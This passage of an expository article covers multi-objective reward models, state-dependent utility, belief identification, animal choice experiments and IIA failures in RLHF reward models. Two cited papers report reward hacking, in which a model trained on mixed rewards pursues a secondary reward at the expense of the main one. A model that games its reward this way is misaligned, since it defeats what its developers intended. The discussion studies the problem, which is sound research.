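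Most of the ratings tend to be higher when an answer is longer, so the second formula subtracts a multiple λ_i of the verbosity rating from each one. The designers chose each λ_i so that the corrected rating has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This lets ArmoRM penalise length even though the gate can't produce negative weights.

Wang and colleagues first fitted the 19 ratings, then froze them and trained only the gate, which sets the weights, on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Because the gate takes only the prompt as input, all answers to the same prompt get the same weights. For any one prompt, ArmoRM therefore ranks answers by a fixed function, and adding another answer can't change the order of the others.

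ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. The ordinary reward model that supplied its base network scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3%, and from difficult chat questions. This comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings and used the correction for length. Newer models have overtaken it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports 73.6 for its four-billion-parameter model on the harder RewardBench 2, against 66.5 for ArmoRM.

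### Are changing weights better than fixed ones?

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared flexible and fixed weights more directly. Its model learns several scoring functions from pairs of answers, without anyone naming the objectives in advance, and a small router weights them according to the prompt and a description of what the user wants. The model picked the preferred answer 78.3% of the time on one test set, against 76.0% for a version with fixed weights. On another, the figures were 82.2% and 78.4%. In the first test, the router improved accuracy on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but reduced it on complexity and verbosity. The router had also learned from 50 extra examples per attribute, so the flexible weights may not account for all of the improvement.

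MiCRo doesn't add scores in the way that ArmoRM does. Each scoring function gives a probability that answer a is better than answer b, and the router averages the probabilities:

P(a preferred to b) = Σ_k f_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b))

where f_k(x) is the weight on scoring function k and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the lottery from the first section, with scoring functions in place of shards. The difference from adding scores can be large. Suppose two functions have equal weights, and one favours a by 10 points while the other favours b by 1. Averaging the scores gives a a lead of 4.5 points and a probability of 0.99. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.63, because the first function can't use its strong preference to outvote the second.

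Shen and colleagues chose this design to represent groups of people who disagree. They prove that if preferences come from several such groups, a model with a single reward function has some error that more capacity cannot remove, and that this error grows as the groups differ more. This is a good argument for having several scoring functions, but it applies more to disagreement between people than to a single agent whose priorities shift.

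Fixed weights can also cause problems when a model trains on a main reward and a secondary one. If the weight on the secondary reward is too high, the model learns to pursue that reward at the expense of the main one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that the highest safe weight depends on the prompt. A single weight has to be low enough for the most vulnerable prompt, and for some mixtures of prompts only a weight of zero is low enough. In the paper's experiments, changing the fixed weights affected when the secondary reward became dominant but not the final outcome of training.

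Varying the weights for other reasons may achieve little. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two schemes that adjust the weights during training, one favouring the criteria with the lowest scores and the other those improving fastest. A small Qwen model scored 78.74 and 78.94 with these schemes, and 78.92 with fixed, equal weights.

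### Inside a gated reward model

Weights can change a ranking only when the objectives conflict, and in ArmoRM they may not conflict much. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the directions inside the network for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, so no pair conflicted.

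The objectives seem to rely on partly different components. Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most to the score in each of the four categories and measured how much the lists overlapped, from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical lists). The overlap was 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM, but 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork, a reward model that outputs a single score.

However, a component's direct contribution to ArmoRM's score barely predicted what happened when Nadaf swapped that component's activations between a better and a worse answer (the average rank correlation was −0.03). The test used only one pair of answers in each of three categories, and by default the software replaces ArmoRM's gated sum with a plain average of the 19 directions, so the test may not reveal much about the gate. Still, it suggests that a network's final step can be a simple weighted sum even when the network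 computes the individual scores in a complicated way.

A reward model only scores answers, and a language model trained on those scores needn't have separate values or a gate of its own. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) describes a way to build a gate into the language model. Several experts, each specialised in one objective, make small adjustments to a shared network. At every layer, a gating network uses the current context to set how much of each expert's adjustment to add. The amount can be exactly zero, as in the mixture-of-experts models of the previous section. This is close to shard theory, except that the designers supplied the separate objectives and the gate, whereas shards are supposed to emerge from training.

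## When does one utility function still fit?

ArmoRM changes its weights from one prompt to the next, but it ranks all the answers to any one prompt by the same function. Similarly, if the forager's weights depend only on whether there is a predator in the valley, it has one fixed ranking of sites for when there is a predator and another for when there isn't. Economists have worked with agents like this since the 1950s, mostly in the theory of insurance. One utility function fits them, provided it takes the state of the world as an input along with the outcome.

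### Utility that depends on the state

Let an *act* be anything the agent could do, let x_s be the outcome of the act in state s, and let p(s) be the probability the agent gives to that state. In the usual theory, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, Σ_s p(s) · u(x_s). State-dependent utility makes one change:

EU(act) = Σ_s p(s) · u(x_s, s)

A sum of money, for example, can now be worth more to someone in good health than to the same person when ill.

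For the forager, we can set u(a, s) = Σ_i w_i(s) · v_i(a). If it knows the state, maximising this function reproduces its choices exactly. If it doesn't, the expected utility of going to site a is

Σ_s p(s) Σ_i w_i(s) · v_i(a) = Σ_i [Σ_s p(s) · w_i(s)] · v_i(a)

so the forager chooses as if each value had its average weight. Suppose its weights are (1, 1) in peace and (1, 2) with a predator about, and it thinks a predator is present with probability q. Its average weight on safety is then 1 + q. Site B overtakes site A when this exceeds 1.25, so the forager switches to B once it thinks a predator is more than 25% likely.

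Every act gets a single number, so the ranking of acts is complete and transitive, and the forager's choices can't form a cycle. This requires the weights to depend only on the state. If they also varied with the wording or the menu, which later sections discuss, the forager could rank the same two sites differently in the same state.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the classic account of how preferences reveal subjective probabilities, nevertheless excludes some of these agents. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences between acts satisfy his postulates behaves as if it had probabilities for states and a utility function on outcomes alone. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) examines the two postulates that restrict how tastes may vary between states. The third postulate, P3, requires that an agent who prefers x to y overall also prefers x to y given any event that matters to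 its choices. Someone in a dry country violates P3 if they prefer sunglasses to an umbrella overall, but would rather have the umbrella if it rains. The fourth, P4, requires that the size of the prize never affects which of two events the agent would rather bet on.

Baccelli illustrates a violation of P4 with Mr Smith, a character from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and he thinks the two equally likely. A sum x is worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies, because he would be more cautious without her. With a $100 prize, he would rather bet on a 10% event in which she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). With a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) than on the 10% event (0.1 × 9 = 0.9). His beliefs are the same in both cases, and there is nothing wrong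 with his reasoning. Baccelli reasonably concludes that Savage's method of measuring beliefs requires P4, but that a rational agent needn't satisfy it.

### What bets leave open

If an agent's utility can depend on the state, its choices no longer determine its beliefs, because probability and utility affect the choice between bets only through their product, p(s) · u(x, s). For example, two agents might bet on whether a place is dangerous, with winnings in units of some good.

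| | Probability of danger | Worth of a unit in safety | Worth of a unit in danger | Product for safety | Product for danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 50% | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Agent 1 thinks danger is 50% likely and cares four times as much about what it has in danger as about what it has in safety. Agent 2 thinks danger is 80% likely and cares equally about what it has in either state. Agent 2's products of probability and weight are both 0.4 times agent 1's, so the two agents rank all bets the same way. Either would give up to four units in safety for one unit in danger.

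For any agent of this kind, we can replace p(s) with any other probabilities q(s) that are above zero in the same states, and replace u(x, s) with u(x, s) · p(s)/q(s). Every expected utility stays the same because q(s) cancels.

Satisfying Savage's postulates doesn't solve the problem. Agent 1 satisfies the two postulates about tastes, since it always prefers more units to fewer and its utility in danger is just a multiple of its utility in safety. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) distinguishes state-independent *preferences*, which we can test by observing choices, from state-independent *utilities*, which we have to assume. Savage's method assumes them, so we would infer from it that agent 1 thinks danger 80% likely. The error can be larger if, for example, Mr Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that money would mean nothing to him. He would then never bet on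 her death, and we would infer that he thinks it impossible.

Savage acknowledged this problem in a letter to Aumann, quoted in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022): "The problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it." One defence is that the problem doesn't affect predictions about bets, because all the possible combinations of beliefs and utilities give the same predictions. Tsakas replies that we often want to know beliefs for other reasons. For example, an investor may ask a property expert about future house prices without caring whether the expert plans to buy a house.

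Random choice doesn't let us separate probability from utility either. If an agent chooses by softmax, we can infer how far apart two options score from its choice probabilities. But Charles-Cadogan (2026) proves in *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* that even when we know the rule linking score gaps to choice probabilities, repeated choices identify only the product of probability and utility, unless we measure utility separately.

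Anyone trying to infer an AI system's beliefs or values from its behaviour faces the same difficulty. A system that keeps stopping to run extra safety checks might think accidents are likely, or it might think they are unlikely but very bad. A developer needs to know which is true before using the system's accident forecasts. The developer also needs to know before correcting the behaviour, since the system may need better information in the first case and different values in the second.

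If the system updates correctly, we can't find out by giving it new evidence. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both see something that is twice as likely in danger as in safety. Each doubles its odds of danger and will now give up eight units in safety for one in danger. Their choices would differ only if we could set the probability itself. If both became convinced that danger was exactly 50% likely, agent 1 would still give up four units in safety for one in danger, but agent 2 would give up only one.

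### Extra data that could separate beliefs from values

Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed something close to this in 1983. They added hypothetical preferences to the agent's ordinary ones, asking what it would choose if the states had stated probabilities. Baccelli notes that a single set of stated probabilities isn't enough to identify beliefs uniquely. We would also have to trust that the agent had really adopted those probabilities.

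A later theorem by Karni and Schmeidler uses richer comparisons, such as Mr Smith's preference between "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed", or between lotteries over such outcomes. Each lottery comes with its own probabilities, so his answers give u(x, s) without depending on his beliefs about the operation. Dividing the products from his ordinary bets by these utilities then gives p(s), as long as his hypothetical and ordinary preferences agree within each state. This fails for the Mr Smith who wouldn't care about money after his wife's death, because his utility in that state doesn't vary. But his answers would at least show that he refuses to bet because he doesn't care about the money, not because he thinks her death impossible.

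However, nobody could ever face such a choice, since it would mean choosing whether the operation had succeeded. Baccelli argues that when the agent can't influence the events in question, any complete solution has to go beyond choices in some such way. It is easy to ask a language model about impossible choices, but its answers would help only if they reflected the same utilities that drive its actions.

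Jacques Drèze had suggested another approach in 1961, based on studying agents who can influence the state. If an agent will receive the same prize either way but still works to bring about one state, it presumably prefers getting the prize in that state. This method requires observing choices of both bets and actions, and the two can be hard to separate. An archer who stands to win $100 by missing a target may miss on purpose, so accepting that bet reveals little about the archer's confidence. The method also doesn't work for events the agent can't affect, such as those that have already happened, and Baccelli (2019) finds that the ability to influence events is not generally enough to identify beliefs. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, which builds on Karni's work, adds signals that the agent may receive before choosing an action and a bet. The pattern of the agent's choices can then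 reveal which bets would give it the same utility whatever happened.

Tsakas's 2023 method uses ordinary bets, but on something other than the event of interest. Suppose a woman's husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference would mean she thinks he is 90% likely to recover. But she may value money much more if he recovers and they can spend it together.

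Now suppose he joins a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took, so her bets on that question reveal her real beliefs. Say she gives an 80% chance that he took the drug if he recovers, and 40% if he doesn't. If r is her overall probability of recovery, then

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

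and r = 0.25. The chance that he both recovers and took the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Since half of patients get the placebo, her probability of recovery given the placebo is 0.05/0.5 = 10%. The placebo has no effect, so this is also what she believed before the trial came up. Together with her attitude to the insurance, it implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

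This requires only two elicited probabilities, far less than most alternatives require. But we have to assume that she accepts the 50% figure, thinks the placebo does nothing, and doesn't care about the drug for its own sake. We can't verify these assumptions from her choices alone, though they are easier to defend than assuming that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

Sometimes it is enough to know whether a stated belief is too high or too low. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) shows how to learn this from one extra choice. A Democrat first reports the probability that the Democratic candidate will win, under a scheme that rewards accuracy with a better chance of a prize. The experimenter then offers a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, or neither. The second gives either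 the prize or the donation, but not both. Choosing the first toss suggests that the prize is worth more to the Democrat if the candidate wins, in which case the reported probability was too high.

The problem may also be smaller for agents who don't maximise expected utility. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, shows that choices often identify both beliefs and utilities in more general models of how people treat unknown probabilities. This doesn't help with agents who do maximise expected utility, such as our forager.

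### Can any behaviour be made to fit?

As we saw in the first section, a utility function becomes empty if every change of context may count as a new outcome.

The philosopher John Broome pressed this point in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the story of Maurice, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This is a cycle, so no ranking of the three fits. But Maurice explains that turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly, while turning down Rome would not. If we split staying at home into two outcomes, the cycle disappears:

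home (having turned down Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (having turned down mountaineering)

We could do the same with any cycle, and transitivity would then rule out nothing.

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can distinguish as many outcomes as we like, but the agent must be indifferent between any two that don't differ in this way.

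This rule gives sensible results for most of the forager's contexts. Feeding near a predator is worse than feeding in peace, so the two are different outcomes. Eating when hungry differs from eating when full, but eating at six is the same outcome as eating at five if nothing else has changed. Calling site B "sheltered" or "sparse" makes no difference to an animal that knows what is there. We don't need to split any outcomes to explain why the diner switched from salmon to steak, because the longer menu changed only the diner's beliefs about the kitchen.

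Other cases are harder. Some people enjoy a wine more when it has an expensive label, and if their pleasure is real, the label seems to have changed the outcome. Mamou takes Broome's rule to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, but wanting to avoid looking like a coward is a fairly ordinary motive. To apply the rule, we need a view about what is rational to care about, which we can't get from the agent's choices. The rule also conflicts with the view, usually traced to Hume, that any consistent preferences are rational.

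James Dreier tried to avoid this by asking what the agent itself cares about. Maurice's cycle is acceptable if he would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices for a different reason. She loves skiing, but visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so in her case we should split Rome into two outcomes. Her choices make as much sense as Maurice's, but she fails Dreier's test because she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, whichever trip she turned down. Checking every possible split would solve this problem, but an agent would then have to answer a great many questions about impossible options. Mamou concludes that decision theory needs a separate theory of how agents represent their options.

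Savage himself responded to the Mr Smith example by writing the state into the outcome, but Baccelli points out that this also creates a technical problem. The theory requires the agent to rank acts that lead to any outcome in any state, so the forager would have to rank an act that results in "feeding at A in peace" while a predator is nearby.

We can at least tell whether a utility function has become empty without settling what is rational. A function that treats every occasion as a new outcome is empty because no choice could contradict it. A function that depends only on the site and the predator can be wrong, since it implies that the forager will rank the sites the same way whenever the predator returns, regardless of the hour or what anyone calls the sites. It also lets us predict one choice from another. Suppose there is a site D with food 5 and safety 5. If the forager switches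 from A to B when a predator is 25% likely, the function implies that it will switch from A to D at 50%. If we observed it switching to D at 10%, we would have to reject the function.

### Animals whose needs change

Biologists face this question when animals appear to choose inconsistently. Many experiments add a poor option, or *decoy*, to see whether it alters the choice between two better ones. Researchers can tell people about the options, but animals have to learn about them by trying them, which in feeding experiments changes how much they have eaten.

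Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, tested whether this could explain the results. Their starlings chose between a larger reward after a longer delay and a smaller reward after a shorter one. Both gave 0.5 units of food per second of delay. The two decoys each gave 0.25 units per second, but the birds got more food over a session with one decoy than with the other.

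The researchers first left out the decoys and used extra food to imitate their effects on intake. The birds favoured the larger reward more strongly when they had eaten less (p < 0.01). They then used real decoys with two groups of six birds. In one group, preference for the larger reward tended to be stronger with the poorer decoy (p = 0.06). In the other, extra food evened out the birds' intake, and preference showed no detectable difference between decoys (p = 0.68).

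The first group also seemed to violate *regularity*, the principle that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, but only when the researchers compared sessions with different decoys, and so different intakes (p = 0.049). Within the same sessions, choices with and without the decoy did not differ significantly.

With only six birds in a group, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one, and two of these p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The change over time is stronger evidence. In the first group, preference for the larger reward grew faster over a session with the poorer decoy (p = 0.006), as we would expect if the difference in hunger was also growing. This didn't happen when intake was equal (p = 0.32).

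Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that a hungry bird benefits more from extra food, so it loses more by choosing the worse option and chooses it less often. In our terms, hunger would increase all the weights together. The birds favoured the larger reward overall, and hunger made their choices more decisive, as lowering the temperature does in the softmax rule.

Hunger might also explain an earlier result with grey jays. Jays that had been choosing between one raisin and three were later less willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins than jays that had only been offered one at a time. The original study treated this as a bias, but the first group had already collected about 62 raisins each, compared with about 25 for the second, so it may have been less hungry. Schuck-Paim and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they don't claim hunger accounts for every inconsistency in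 animal choice.

An animal can also look inconsistent because an observer sees only one step of a longer plan. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal that maximises its rate of food intake can violate transitivity and let options it doesn't choose affect its choices. This can happen when an option may soon disappear or a better one may soon return. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time.

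Suppose house A would take three months and earn $20,000, and house B would take twelve months and earn $50,000. Both will sell to someone else if the developer doesn't buy them today. With a year to plan for, the developer buys B. Now add house C, which takes nine months, earns $40,000 and will stay on the market for six months. The developer should buy A today and C in three months, for a total of $60,000. Adding C switches today's purchase from B to A, although the developer wants the most profit over the year in both cases. According to *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, the foraging model produces such violations only when options may be unavailable later, which is normal in the wild. A laboratory animal might follow the same rule even if the experiment gives it no reason to.

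Other findings are harder to explain with a stable utility function. In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik describe starlings that learned about two sources of identical food, one when they were hungrier and the other when they were less hungry. The birds later preferred the source they had used when hungrier, however hungry they were when tested. A utility function that depends only on the food and the bird's present hunger can't produce this preference, because both are the same for the two sources.

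In the roundworm *C. elegans*, an added option seems to affect choices through the senses. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that about twice as many worms went to one odour as to another when the third option was a neutral liquid. Replacing the liquid with a third odour reversed this preference, again by about two to one, although only about 10% of the worms went to the third odour. The study attributes the reversal to odours changing one another's effects within single sensory neurons, which doesn't require any change in the worms' needs or plans.

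## Does adding an option change the odds between the others?

The roundworms' odds of choosing one odour over another depended on what the third option was. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that excludes such changes. *Luce's choice axiom* requires the odds between two options to be the same on every menu that contains both:

P(a | M) / P(b | M) = P(a | N) / P(b | N)

where P(a | M) is the probability of choosing a from menu M, and N is any other menu with a and b on it. The usual name for this property is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA.

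### Why softmax keeps the odds fixed

The softmax rule divides the exponential of each option's logit by the same total. When we take the ratio of two probabilities, the total cancels, which leaves

ln [P(a | M) / P(b | M)] = (S(a, c) − S(b, c)) / τ

No other option appears on the right-hand side. At temperature 1 and equal weights, site A leads site B by one point, so the forager's odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A. Adding site C, which scores 7, lowers the probability of A from 0.731 to 0.721 and that of B from 0.269 to 0.265, but the odds between A and B stay at about 2.7 to 1.

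Conversely, if a chooser obeys Luce's axiom and gives every option some chance, some set of scores reproduces its choices through softmax. Economists call the softmax rule the *multinomial logit* model, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, treat the axiom and the model as equivalent. They also point out that classical tests of the axiom require data on every menu, which real datasets rarely have, and they give a condition that works for any collection of menus.

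We can also derive softmax from random noise. Suppose an agent adds an independent random amount, drawn from an extreme-value distribution, to each option's score and chooses the option with the highest total. The choice probabilities are then those of softmax. According to Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), the economist Daniel McFadden proved in 1974 that the softmax formula also implies this distribution.

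Weights that depend on the state of the world don't break IIA within any one state. When a predator arrives and the forager's weights become (1, 2), the odds change to about 20 to 1 in favour of B, but adding site C while the predator is there leaves them the same. An observer can see IIA fail only if the menu changes the logits or the observer has combined choices from different contexts. For example, if the sight of site C moved the weights from (1, 1) to (1, 2), adding C would change the odds from 2.7 to 1 in favour of A to about 20 to 1 in favour of B.

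### Two moods and two buses

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960, and later writers have retold the objection with buses. In *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, a traveller can go by car, red bus or blue bus, and the two buses offer identical service.

Suppose the traveller is in a mood to drive half the time and to take the bus the other half, and an observer can't tell which. When the only bus is red, the traveller drives half the time. Adding a blue bus gives the traveller no new reason not to drive, so the traveller still drives half the time and divides the other half between the two buses.

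| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus | Odds of car to red bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and red bus only | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1:1 |
| All three, under Luce's axiom | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1:1 |
| All three, with hidden moods | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2:1 |

The traveller may still follow softmax in each mood. Say the car's logit is five points above each bus's in one mood and five points below in the other. Within each mood, the odds between the car and the red bus are about 148 to 1 in favour of the preferred option, with or without a blue bus. But averaged equally over the two moods, adding the blue bus leaves the car with 49.5% of the trips and each bus with 25.2%, so the odds of the car against the red bus go from 1:1 to almost 2:1. The blue bus takes nearly all its trips from the red bus because the traveller rarely chooses either bus when in the mood for the car.

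A hidden mood acts like random noise that affects both buses together, whereas softmax requires separate noise for each option. So if IIA fails in pooled data, we can't conclude that the menu changed anything inside the agent. It may fail only because the observer doesn't know which context each choice came from.

### Mixed logit and the regularity test

Economists handle hidden contexts with the *mixed logit* model, which averages softmax probabilities over a distribution of weights. In our notation, with the temperature set to 1, the formula in McFadden and Train (2000), *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, is

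P(a | M) = ∫ [ exp(Σ_i w_i · v_i(a)) / Σ_{b in M} exp(Σ_i w_i · v_i(b)) ] dG(w)

where G is the distribution of the weights. This is the forager's weighted sum with weights drawn at random. The traveller with two moods is a simple case, in which G has only two possible sets of weights. Economists usually take G to describe differences between people, but the formula works equally well for one agent whose weights vary from one occasion to the next.

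In a *random utility model*, the agent draws a utility function at random, without regard to the menu, and picks the option with the highest utility. McFadden and Train prove that, under mild technical conditions, mixed logit models can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as we like.

In the proof, the modeller can use as many values as necessary, and each can be a complicated function of the options' attributes. With only a few values, mixed logit can be much less flexible. Suppose site M is halfway between A and B, with food 5.5 and safety 5. Whatever the weights, M's total is halfway between theirs, so without noise M can never come first or last. A fixed bonus could put M first at some weights, but then no weights would put it last.

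Chang, Narita and Saito (2022) show when this problem arises in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*. Barring coincidences, a mixed logit model with K values and n options can approximate every random utility model only if K is at least n − 1. They apply this to data on four fishing sites that differ in price and quality, where K is 2 but four options require at least 3. The model can't closely approximate half of the possible rankings of the sites, and even the best version sometimes gets a choice probability wrong by more than 70 percentage points. So if random shifts in a few weights can't explain an agent's choices, the agent may still be drawing from a set of fixed utility functions, but may have more values than the observer has measured.

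In any mixture of fixed utilities, however many values there are, adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. This property is called regularity. A new option adds a positive term to the softmax denominator and leaves the existing numerators unchanged, so every existing option becomes less likely. This happens at every set of weights, so it also happens on average. Random utility models in general also obey regularity, because an existing option that ranks first after the addition also ranked first before it.

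The traveller passes this test because the car's share stays at a half and the red bus's share falls. The forager whose weights shift when it sees site C fails, because its probability of choosing B rises from 0.27 to 0.95. No mixture of fixed utility functions can produce that rise, so some option's score must depend on which other options are available. People fail the test too. The best-known example is the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more popular.

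The conclusion holds only if the mixture of contexts is the same for every menu. In the starling experiments, for example, changing the decoy also changed how hungry the birds were. A new option that gives the agent information, as the frog's legs did for the diner, can also change which state the agent believes it is in.

Passing the regularity test also doesn't prove that a mixture of fixed utility functions fits. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 50% of the time. Adding C alone lowers A's share to 45%, adding D alone also lowers it to 45%, and adding both lowers it to 30%. Regularity holds at each step. But if a mixture fit, C would replace A as the top choice on 5% of all occasions, and so would D. Together they could lower A's share by at most 10 percentage points, to 40%, so a mixture can't produce the observed 30%. The full test for random utility models consists of many inequalities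 of this kind and requires data from every menu.

### Networks that read the whole menu

A language model ends with a softmax, so blocking some words after the network has computed its logits doesn't change the odds between the remaining words. In this sense, the model obeys Luce's axiom. But when a prompt lists several options, attention lets the network combine information from all of them before it computes any logits, so the logit for choosing A can depend on whether C is on the list. For instance, the text describing C can draw attention away from the other options or open a gate that strengthens a concern for safety.

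McFadden and Train mention an older model, sometimes called "mother logit", in which each option's score may depend on the attributes of every option. It can approximate choice patterns that no random utility model allows. Its probabilities still come from softmax, but Luce's axiom fails because adding an option can change the other options' scores.

A network that scores each option separately can't do this, however many layers it has. ArmoRM is an example, since its gate reads the prompt but not the competing answers. In *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2020) get around the limit by letting the weights depend on the menu s:

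g(x | s) = Σ_i w_i(s) · v_i(x)

Here g is the total score of option x. This is the forager's weighted sum with the menu as the context. Their full model also changes the scores:

g(x | s) = Σ_i w(s_i) · μ(v_i(x) − r(s_i))

where s_i is the list of scores that the options on the menu get from value i. A small network r turns this list into a reference point, and another, w, turns it into a weight. The function μ is S-shaped and can be steeper for scores below the reference point, so that a loss can count for more than a gain of the same size.

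The researchers tested the model on users' choices of flights, hotels and news stories, mostly from menus of up to ten options. In an earlier version of the paper, Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019) also reported results for menu-dependent weights alone. The table shows how often each model's top prediction matched the user's choice.

| Model | Scores depend on the menu? | Flights | Hotels | News |
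|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | No | 38.4% | 30.1% | 37.7% |
| SVMRank, a ranking method | No | 40.3% | 31.3% | 37.7% |
| Mixed logit | No | 38.0% | 27.3% | 37.7% |
| Deep Sets, a general network for sets | Yes | 40.4% | 29.9% | 37.5% |
| Menu-dependent weights only | Yes | 40.0% | 31.3% | 37.9% |
| Full model | Yes | 45.4% | 31.5% | 38.0% |

The full model did much better on flights but only slightly better on hotels and news. Changing only the weights helped little, and on flights it did no better than SVMRank, which satisfies IIA. So the flight data support menu-dependent scores of some kind, but not menu-dependent weights in particular.

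Rosenfeld and colleagues also measured how often a model's prediction changed when they removed an option it hadn't predicted. As they gave their model more values, its predictions changed more often and its accuracy rose, although four values gave about 90% of the gain in accuracy. Most of the changes were on menus where ordinary logit had predicted the wrong option. Deep Sets, with about 20 times as many parameters, changed its predictions far more often and was less accurate.

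Better predictions from a model that uses the list of flights don't prove that each user's priorities changed with the menu. The datasets contain very little information about users, and the list may reveal something about who is searching. If business travellers and holidaymakers tend to see different lists, the model can use the list to infer which kind of traveller is choosing. That could improve its predictions even if every traveller had fixed weights.

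### What goes wrong when reward models assume IIA

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model using a reward model trained on people's choices. The standard reward model assumes that people choose between answers by softmax, with a fixed score for each answer, which implies IIA. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) shows that this assumption can lead the reward model to give higher scores to answers that most people like less.

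Reward models have the same problem as in the bus example. Suppose 60% of people like one type of answer, 40% like another, and nobody cares which answer of their favourite type they get. If a menu has two answers of the popular type and one of the other, supporters of the popular type split evenly between its two answers, so each gets 30% and the third gets 40%. To fit these shares, the reward model must score the less popular type higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. With one answer of each type, the shares would be 60% and 40%, and the reward model would rank the two types correctly.

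More generally, on menus that contain both types, the popular type loses if its share of the choices is smaller than its share of the places. A good language model can make this more likely by writing more answers of the popular type. If it writes the popular type 80% of the time and each menu has four answers, the popular type fills about 66% of the places on mixed menus, so it loses even if it wins 60% of the choices there.

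Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, instructing it to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each training menu instead had one concise answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the concise answers higher. This happened because the three informative answers split 70% of the choices, so each got about 23%, less than the concise answer's 30%.

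The experiment used a single question and simulated annotators. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in the most common approach, which compares answers in pairs. They suggest that developers who use longer menus could convert each choice into several pairwise ones. But this wouldn't help here if the chosen answer counted as beating the other three. The concise answer would beat each informative answer on 30% of menus and lose to it on 23%, so the bias would be the same. Asking annotators to rank all four answers would avoid the problem, because 70% of them would put every informative answer above the concise one.

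Some training methods fail even with pairs of answers. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, drops the separate reward model and uses the log of an answer's probability as its reward. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, there are two types of answer, one with 10 possible wordings and one with n, and 60% of people prefer the first. With enough data, the language model gives the first type with probability 15/(15 + n). This is 60% if n is 10, as it should be, but only 13% if n is 100. Long answers can usually be worded in more ways than short ones, so the method could favour long answers that most people don't want.

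Xu and colleagues left designing a better method to others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes one, but for a different failure of independence. It builds on a proof that standard RLHF ranks answers the way a Borda count does, giving an answer one point each time a person prefers it to another answer. Suppose three out of five people prefer blue to red and the other two prefer red to blue, so blue wins. If green is then added, and the first three people rank it last while the other two rank it between red and blue, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

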